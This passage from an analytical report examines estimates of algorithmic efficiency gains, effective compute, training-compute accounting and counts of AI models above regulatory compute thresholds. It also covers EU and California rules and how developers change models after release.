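| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |

A low *k* raises the result in two ways. Compute explains less of the progress, which leaves a larger rise in *b*, and each unit of *b* is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 would mean no algorithmic progress.

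With the average slope, fivefold growth in compute adds 0.27 units a year. Better recipes add 0.30, for a total close to the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured at the frontier. This suggests that compute and algorithms contribute about equally, but the sum is weak evidence for that split because *b* is by definition whatever capability the compute term leaves unexplained. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a forum post, cites two researchers who also put software's share at about half.

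### Why other estimates range from 2 to 60

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, another forum post, collects three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 times a year, and a study of the falling prices of open models found about 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study, but *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites published estimates as high as 60.

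Some of the difference comes from what researchers count as performance. Epoch AI's earlier work measured how well models predicted two standard collections of text. Training a model to reason through problems may improve that kind of prediction only a little but raise its benchmark scores a lot, so the ECI can reflect an efficiency gain that the older measure would not.

Estimates also depend on the scale at which researchers compare two recipes. For pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the gain at about 2.1 times a year and 3,360 times over the whole period. Changes that help more as compute grows account for a factor of 1,309 of that total, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. The researchers' summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reports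 that most of the innovations they tested had small benefits that did not grow with scale.

In the equation for *C*, an innovation with a fixed benefit raises *b*, while one that helps more as compute grows raises *k*. Suppose a new method raises *k* from 0.16 to 0.17 and performs the same as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP. To match the new method, the old one would need 1.3 times as much compute at 10²² FLOP and 2.4 times as much at 10²⁶ FLOP. A small laboratory would barely notice the improvement. Some apparently steady algorithmic progress may therefore result from growing compute budgets, and would slow if budgets stopped growing. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the same gain at every scale, and that they lack the data to test this assumption.

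The highest estimate of efficiency gains is for developers catching up to capabilities that others have already reached. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each level on the Artificial Analysis index, the paper finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before. The efficiency gain at that level is the rate at which this minimum falls. The weighted average across levels is about 60 times a year, and the median is 16. The author expects a rate of about 20, with a range from 2 to 200.

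| Source | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training methods, as compute budgets grow | 2.1× |
| Epoch AI's earlier estimate | Prediction of standard texts | 2.8× |
| Ho and colleagues | Models that led in capability | 6× (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best recipe so far | 9× (3 to 40) |
| MIRI | Models that reached an old score most cheaply | 16× (median), 60× (weighted mean) |

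Matching an old result is easier than setting a record, because followers know that it's possible and can copy published methods or train on the leader's outputs. Critics of the 60-fold figure add that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks and to use reasoning. Defenders of the figure reply that reasoning is a better algorithm, much as the transformer was. This is a fair reply about training, but a reasoning model also uses more compute on each answer, which a comparison of training compute doesn't count.

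Selection probably makes the catch-up rate too high as well. The model listed as using the least compute for a given capability is often one whose compute estimate is too low. If five models with Likely labels had all used the same compute, and their estimates had independent errors, the lowest estimate would typically be about five times too low. As more models enter the database, this error grows and looks like extra progress. On the other hand, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the forum version of the analysis, leaves out closed models without good compute estimates, which its author expects to bias the result downwards.

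None of these studies can show exactly what improved. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may explain most of the gain, in which case calling it "algorithmic" is misleading.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum forecast, compares a large model of 2026 with a possible model of 2028. The later model would use 15 times as much physical compute. It would also be sparser, with a smaller share of its parameters active, which would make each operation about twice as useful. Its effective compute would therefore be 30 times as high, or perhaps only 20 times, because there may not be enough training data for a model of that size.

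The factor of two in this example comes from separate experiments on sparse models, so later evidence could show that it's wrong. But if someone infers the efficiency gain from the capability scores, nothing can contradict it. In the notation used above, effective compute *E* is *F* multiplied by exp(*b*/*k*), and *b* is what remains of *C* after subtracting *k* log *F*:

$$E = F\,e^{b/k} = F\,e^{(C - k\log F)/k} = e^{C/k}$$

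Physical compute cancels out of the formula. If an estimate of *F* is ten times too low, the efficiency gain comes out ten times too high and *E* stays the same. A graph of capability against effective compute calculated this way would show a perfect relationship even if every compute estimate in the database were a random number. Effective compute can help explain or predict capability only if the efficiency gain is estimated independently, such as by training small models with and without a new method. Even then, the gain may differ at the scale of a leading model.

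### The break between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100 times with each full generation of GPT. If that trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released about five months later, very likely used less. Ho and colleagues still rate GPT-5 as more capable, at 2.65 compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5.

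At the average slope, closing that gap with GPT-4.5's recipe would take 28 times its training compute. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, it would provide a factor of only about 2.2 in five months. But GPT-5's score comes from its high setting, and GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, so some of the 28-fold difference comes from extra computation when answering, not from more efficient training.

Epoch AI attributes most of the change to post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training. Developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, new techniques for training reasoning models made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that once took $200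 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments and too much time, while rivals, especially Anthropic, were ahead of OpenAI in coding. Suitable training data for these techniques was also scarce.

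For much of the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, the most capable models were not the ones trained with the most compute. The compute of the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, a rate that compounds to 56-fold over that period. Most of the models that led on capability, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Some larger models existed, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but they weren't clearly better.

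### What a pre-training count leaves out

Reinforcement learning compute is calculated differently from pre-training compute. The model first generates attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. In some methods, a frozen reference copy then evaluates the attempts, which takes another two. Training on the attempts takes the usual six. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up these three parts. For a model of Kimi K2's size, one trillion tokens of this kind of training would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 11% of its pre-training compute.

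Generating correct solutions to train on takes more compute when the model usually fails. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also counts the attempts that a developer throws away. If a model needs ten attempts of equal length to find one correct solution, generating them takes more than three times as much compute as training on the solution. Other models may also grade the attempts. For Thomson 1, each reinforcement-learning stage reserved 32 extra chips for grading, and *Thomson* includes them in the total. An estimate based only on the model's size and the tokens it trained on would leave out the compute used for both generation and grading.

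Post-training compute mattered little when it was 1% of pre-training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would go from using 1% as much compute as pre-training to using the same amount in eight months, so Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to end within about a year.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, makes it unclear how much compute to count. If the small model took 10²⁴ FLOP and its teacher took 10²⁶, the total is either 10²⁴ FLOP or about 100 times that, depending on whether the teacher's compute is included. Synthetic data, meaning training material that another model wrote, poses the same problem. Ho and colleagues avoided it by excluding distilled models when they calculated the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's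 database includes the compute of a pre-trained base model when a developer builds on one, and records fine-tuning in a separate column.

Training compute doesn't include the inference budget. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.4 ECI points from a larger budget, about as much as it would gain from tripling its training compute if the average Llama slope applies to it.

Developing a model also takes more than the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year it released a flagship that took less compute to train. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to neither training runs nor serving users. A better training recipe can take many experiments to find, so a fall in training compute doesn't mean that progress has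 become cheap.

### Which models have an estimate?

Costa's audit found a compute estimate for only 8 of 27 closed systems. Combined with its count of time horizons, this gives the following record for all 62 systems in the sample:

| | Has a METR time horizon | No time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a compute estimate** | 7 | 36 |
| **No compute estimate** | 19 | 0 |

Only seven systems have both a training compute figure and a time horizon, and they all come from a short period. A line through them looks smooth, but Costa points out that researchers can't use it to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, better data or larger inference budgets.

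Filling in missing compute figures with averages would make the data worse, because the figures aren't missing at random. Whether a developer publishes compute depends on the company, the date and whether anyone can download the weights. If companies tend to stop publishing compute just as they find more efficient training methods, the remaining data will understate efficiency gains at the frontier.

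As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives an informal guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

OpenAI has given one clue about the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls the model's training run the first on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. If each chip had a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure *Thomson* uses for Nvidia's B200, 100,000 of them would perform 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) in a month at 30% utilisation. In six months at 50%, they would perform ten times as many.

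Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but the chip count isn't enough to tell whether it did. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times the pre-training compute of Kimi K2, or roughly 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is well within the range for Astra.

### Chips, spending and inference capacity

Because developers say little about individual models, Epoch AI also tracks whole companies' computing resources. It measures them in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with that of Nvidia's H100. The *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second.

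OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts into chips:

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | about 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | about 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | about 1.7 million |

This capacity grew about fourfold a year, similar to the long-run growth in compute for the largest training runs. Epoch AI cautions that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the two growth rates may have diverged since then.

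A company's computing capacity limits the size of its training runs, but actual runs can be much smaller than that limit. If OpenAI had used all 1.7 million of its H100-equivalents for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could have done about 10²⁸ operations on 8-bit numbers, 20 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. But it would have had no capacity left for customers or experiments.

Other companies disclose less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind at anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between AI research, cloud customers and other products. Worldwide totals are also uncertain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that most chip companies don't publish exact sales, so all the figures in Epoch AI's sales database are estimates.

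Spending data is more up to date. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. But total spending doesn't show how much went into making models better, because it can rise when a company gains customers, even if its training runs stay the same size. Epoch AI splits Anthropic's 2025 compute bill into about $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for running models for customers.

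These trackers can at least show whether the supply of compute is keeping pace with the largest training runs. Epoch AI reports that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster, at five times a year. Developers can sustain that rate for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but not indefinitely.

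A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to how much work it can do once a model is in use. Generating long answers also depends on memory and on how fast chips communicate, so in November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for both. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. Even so, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage could lead developers to give users smaller inference budgets than those they used to get their published scores.

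## What does a count of models above a compute threshold show?

The simplest compute tracker counts the models above a fixed amount of training compute, usually 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, because laws use those figures. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. Its *Data on AI Models* dates the first, GPT-4, to March 2023 and shows about two more a month during 2024.

To find models above the threshold, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware, searched leaderboards for models as good as the weakest ones known to qualify, and checked the most-downloaded open models. It has a compute figure for 25 of the 33 models on its list. It included the other eight, among them OpenAI's o1 and its video generator Sora, because their quality and their developers' hardware suggest they belong there. Epoch AI labels ten entries Speculative, and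 it names another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out. The total would be 23 if all ten speculative entries were wrong, and 55 if the whole list were right and all 22 doubtful models belonged on it too.

The list is also out of date. The page still gave a total of 33 in November 2026, but its newest entries, such as Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025. The list doesn't include Grok 4, which had the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

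### Why the count accelerates by itself

The count of models above a fixed compute threshold speeds up even when the number of releases per year and the growth rate of training compute stay constant. Suppose developers release 20 large models a year, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1% and 100% of the compute of the largest training run. The largest run's compute grows fivefold a year and reaches the threshold on the first day.

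A fivefold increase is 0.70 orders of magnitude, so after one year 35% of the range is above the line, and after two years 70% is. The number of new models above the line therefore grows steadily, and the running total grows with the square of time:

$$N(t) = \frac{20 \times 0.70}{2 \times 2}\,t^2 \approx 3.5\,t^2$$

| Year | New models above the line | Total above the line | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
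|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 14 | 10 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 31 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 51 | 10 |

The formula stops applying after 2.9 years, when even the smallest new model is above the threshold. From then on, the total rises by 20 a year.

The effect remains even if compute grows more slowly. If the largest run grew only 2.5-fold a year, the totals after one, two and three years would be 2, 8 and 18. If the largest run stopped growing after the first year, seven new models a year would still pass the threshold and the total would triple in the second year, so someone who saw only the count might report a boom.

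*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counted 21 models released in 2022 that were trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and 42 released in 2023. At every threshold from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, it found that after the first model reached that scale, others followed at an increasing rate. Some of that growth came from a real increase in the number of developers, not from an improvement in the best models.

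### Two forecasts from one database

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) start from the world's total AI compute and divide it among models. They expect the total to grow about 4.1-fold a year, an average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 (weighted three-quarters) and a historical rate of 6.3 (weighted one-quarter). They allocate 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

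The largest model each year takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute. This share limits how many models can be that large, since a 50% share leaves enough compute for at most one other model of the same size, while a 5% share leaves enough for 19. Kumar and Manning then assign about 90% of the training compute to models within a factor of ten of the largest and about 9% to the next tenfold band, roughly as in 2017–2023. A program fills each band with randomly drawn models and repeats the calculation 1,000 times.

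Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts by projecting the compute of the largest training run from hardware spending, performance per dollar and training length. It then projects how many notable models will be released each year and uses the historical distribution of training compute to estimate how far below the largest run they will fall.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Epoch AI | New models within a factor of ten of the largest, Kumar and Manning |
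|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 | 14 (7 to 25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 30 | 15 (6 to 29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 | 16 (7 to 31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | | 15 (7 to 35) |

The figures are medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three columns of counts are running totals, and the last column covers each year separately. As in the invented example, the totals above a fixed compute threshold accelerate while the number of models near the frontier hardly changes.

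Epoch AI projects that there will be 235 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2030. The count still reaches 61 in its conservative scenario, which assumes that investment in the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion and that only three models a year come near the frontier. It reaches 528 in the aggressive scenario, which assumes a $1 trillion cluster.

Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they are not independent. They probably differ at the end of 2027 partly because Epoch AI expects the largest training run to keep growing 4.6-fold a year, while Kumar and Manning expect a smaller share of compute to go to training from 2027.

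Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020–2023, and all the true counts fell within its 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence, but they had fitted the method to data from 2017–2023, which includes the test years. Some of the intervals are also very wide. For models above 10²³ FLOP at the end of 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128, and the true count was 54.

Epoch AI ran a stricter test, using only data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. Its predictions were off by an average of five models across the four highest thresholds. But this test extrapolated training compute directly, so it didn't check the assumptions about investment.

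There is little evidence on how accurate the forecasts have been since. Epoch AI's count of models above 10²⁵ FLOP rose from 24 at the end of 2024 to 33 in mid-2025. At that pace it would have reached about 42 by the end of the year, close to Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 45. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens more models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

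Epoch AI projected that 10 models would be above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, but its published estimates put only three there: Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. This gap doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because the closed 2026 releases in Costa's audit had no compute estimates, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra are probably above the threshold.

An official list could settle part of this. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish such a list, covering general-purpose models with systemic risk, and keep it up to date (European Commission, *Article 52*). The list would not be a pure compute count, because the Commission can also designate models on other criteria and developers can ask it to reassess a designation.

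### What counts as one model?

In its projections, Epoch AI counts new training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. But Epoch AI lists GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately among its 33 models, even though it thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

If that model was GPT-4o itself, the same family can add anywhere from one to six to a count:

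| Rule | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One per pre-training run, above 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4o, with o1 and o3 as later versions | 1 |
| One per named release, above 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4o, o1, o3 | 3 |
| One per dated version, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Three snapshots of GPT-4o, plus o1 and o3 | at least 5 |
| One per named release, at a lower line that the small versions also pass | GPT-4o, o1, o3, o1-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini | 6 |

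If every family grew the same way, moving from the first rule to the third would multiply a country's or company's total by five with no additional pre-training. A tracker that switched rules partway through would show a surge in large models.

Different sizes of a model usually have their own training runs, so whether they all count depends on the threshold. Epoch AI puts the training compute of three sizes of Meta's Llama 3 family at 7.2 × 10²³, 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. All three are above 10²³, two are above 10²⁴ and only the largest is above 10²⁵.

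Fine-tuned versions could far outnumber the original models in a count, because anyone can make one from a model with downloadable weights. Epoch AI therefore doesn't count variants of Llama 3.1-405B separately. The count also depends on whether a distilled model's compute includes the compute used to train its teacher. If a teacher is trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and five students with 10²⁴ FLOP each, six models are above 10²⁵ FLOP when the teacher's compute is included for each student, and only one is when it isn't.

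Technical definitions don't settle what counts as a new model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found that definitions of "AI model" were few and inconsistent. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds components such as an interface. This helps separate a new model from a new system prompt, but read literally, it makes every fine-tuned version a new model, since fine-tuning changes the parameters.

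### Models that are missing or misplaced

Epoch AI classes a model as notable in its database if it has a state-of-the-art result, more than 1,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a training cost above $1 million or historical importance. This filter leaves out many smaller models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 were notable and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. A projection based on the 84 covers about a quarter of the known total.

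The filter should matter less at 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run of that size costs tens of millions of dollars, so any model that Epoch AI knows about should pass the filter on cost alone. Secrecy is a bigger problem at this scale. Of the 70 notable models released in 2023 that involved a new training run, 44 had a compute estimate. Companies may also train large models without announcing them, and Rahman and colleagues say they don't know how many of these they have missed.

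The most recent part of a count is too low because some models are discovered late. Citations can take years to accumulate, and details of a training run may come out long after the release. Epoch AI's database shows a small fall in the number of notable models with known compute since 2021, but a copy of the database from a year earlier shows the fall starting sooner. So at least part of the decline comes from models that the database doesn't yet include. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their fit for the same reason.

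The count for a past date can also rise later, when older models are discovered. Rahman and colleagues found 81 models above 10²³ FLOP up to the end of March 2024. By October, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127, plus 94 unconfirmed. The 46 added models outnumber the 42 that the earlier report found for all of 2023, so they probably include older models as well as new releases.

Small revisions to compute estimates can change the count when many models are close to the threshold. Six of the 25 compute figures in Epoch AI's list are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One is for Inflection-2.5, whose developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10²⁵ FLOP because the model outperforms its predecessor, Inflection-2, which had used that much.

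Training-compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually used 7.9 × 10²⁴, and 2.0 × 10²⁵ for a Llama 3 model that used 6.3 × 10²⁴. A count based on these estimates would wrongly include both models.

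Errors like these don't cancel out, because there are more models below a high threshold than above it. Suppose 30 models are slightly below the threshold and 15 are slightly above, and a fifth of each group is misclassified. Six models are then wrongly included and three wrongly excluded, so the count is three too high even though the error rate is the same in both groups.

### How the law draws the unit

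Kumar and Manning caution that their totals are not the number of models a law would cover. The EU AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to models that are available only outside the EU, and companies that modify someone else's model may take on duties of their own.

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The European Commission explains that a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law also presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings additional duties.

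Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes any further training by the same developer, even after the model is on the market. If OpenAI did build o1 on GPT-4o's pre-training run, the guidelines would count the two as one model, though Epoch AI lists them separately.

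The legal count of models depends on who does the training as well as on what the training does. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model creates a new model if the modification takes more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so another company could make very substantial changes without becoming the provider of a new model. Meta, the original developer, could use even more compute on the same changes and still have one model.

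The limit also depends on whether the company modifying a model knows the original training compute or can estimate it. If it can't do either, the limit is one-third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27 guidelines on the scope of obligations*. A company modifying Grok-3 could use 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it relied on Epoch AI's estimate, but only about a 46th of that if it had no estimate.

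California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning toward it. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold without a new pre-training run. A tracker that records only pre-training compute would leave this model out of its count.

### Fixed, relative and capability-based thresholds

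The main advantage of a fixed compute threshold is that developers can calculate before training whether a model will cross it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a practical compromise, because most risks vary continuously but a threshold has to divide developers into those with duties and those without. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP keeps the burden low, because only a few companies can train such models, and only once or twice a year. The proposal depends on raising the threshold over time.

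Whether the EU should raise its compute threshold is still disputed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. The AI Act allows updates but has no formula for them. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change.

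Raising the threshold tenfold once would give regulators who can handle about 45 models only two more years. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the count above 10²⁶ FLOP reaches 47 at the end of 2027, about the same as the count above 10²⁵ FLOP two years earlier.

The case against raising the threshold is that a dangerous model doesn't become safer when other developers build more like it. Algorithmic progress strengthens this argument. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency grows sixfold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 is as capable as one that would have needed about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2023. Raising the threshold because 10²⁵ FLOP has become ordinary would therefore exempt a model far more capable than GPT-4. But at the same rate, matching GPT-4 now takes less than 10²³ FLOP, so leaving the threshold unchanged doesn't keep a fixed level of capability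 under regulation either.

A relative threshold moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator sets the threshold every three months at a tenth of the largest known run. This keeps the regulator's workload stable, at around 15 new models a year, and gives developers some notice. It suits a regulator who wants to watch the leading developers, or who thinks the main risks come from models more powerful than any before them. However, it would stop covering a model that is dangerous in absolute terms once the largest runs had grown enough.

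The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run. If it was Grok 4's, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the informal guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5 is right, the threshold would be 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A new model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be covered under the first threshold but exempt under the second.

Ranking models by compute also keeps the numbers stable, but the cutoff is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Large scale AI models* counted a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute at its release. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives the current definition, which uses the top ten. Charts of frontier models based on these two definitions aren't comparable.

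Capability thresholds use test results instead of compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly counts a model as frontier only if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

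On the ECI, the forum's rule would have set the line at GPT-5's score of 150.0 on 1 September 2026. On 18 November, the anniversary of Gemini 3 Pro's release, the line would have risen to 153.1, and a model scoring 152 would have lost its frontier status. This rule follows capability directly, but the legal boundary rises in the same steps as past record scores, and a developer can't be sure which side a model is on until the model has been tested.

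Capability tests can also identify capable models whose training compute falls below a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the compute-threshold regimes it reviews imposes duties based on inference compute. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more inference compute.

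Compute can still be a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose in work that Kumar and Manning cite. A regulator would use planned compute to decide which models need testing before release, and the test results to decide what further duties apply. For models below the compute threshold, it would need another trigger, such as a high score on an independent benchmark.

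## How much does a model change under the same name?

Compute thresholds and benchmark scores apply to named models, but developers keep changing models after release. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026 and a new version on 13 August. In Epoch AI's September table, the August version scores almost six points higher on the ECI than the April version, which is about five months of progress at the frontier. DeepSeek gave the new version its own date, so anyone can compare the two. Developers make many other changes without a new date, and some without any announcement.

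### What a company can change after release

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes into three layers. The model layer is the weights, which a developer can train further, replace with a distilled version or quantise. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes a model cheaper to run but slightly less exact. The system layer is the software and settings around the weights. The surface layer is the product through which people use the model, such as a chat website or an API, which lets programs send it requests.

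| Layer | What the company changes | Does a dated version identifier reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, by further training or distillation | Yes, if the company gives every new set of weights a new identifier |
| Model | Quantisation | Rarely |
| System | System prompt, safety filters, tools, retrieved documents | No |
| System | Routing between models, inference budget | No |
| Surface | The version behind a chat product, sometimes in the middle of a conversation | No |

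In Costa's equation for a benchmark score, new weights change the capability θ, while a new system prompt or inference budget changes one of the other terms, which can matter just as much. Judging by how much Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained from a reasoning budget, a company could undo several months of progress by quietly cutting a served system's inference budget, without changing the weights or the identifier.

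Many identifiers are undated aliases, which the developer points to whichever version it currently recommends. Abraham and Bucknall traced one alias, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in 19 months. If the switches were evenly spaced, a researcher who spent a month testing deepseek-chat had almost an even chance of starting on one model and finishing on another. Anthropic and Google also document aliases that move to newer versions. All nine developers in the sample offer some versioned identifiers, but only two publish a list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to.

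The same name can also refer to different things at different hosts, the companies that run other developers' models on their own machines. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, but Groq doesn't disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights. Retirement dates also depend on the host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September.

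### How large are the announced updates?

Epoch AI scores dated versions of a model separately, so its September table shows how much scores have changed under some model names. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Model | Earlier version | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024: 122.5 (116.7 to 124.4) | September 2024: 130.4 (124.5 to 132.0) | +7.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026: 149.2 (147.5 to 151.2) | August 2026: 155.2 (153.5 to 157.2) | +5.9 |
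| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024: 127.2 (122.6 to 129.4) | September 2024: 132.7 (128.5 to 133.8) | +5.5 |
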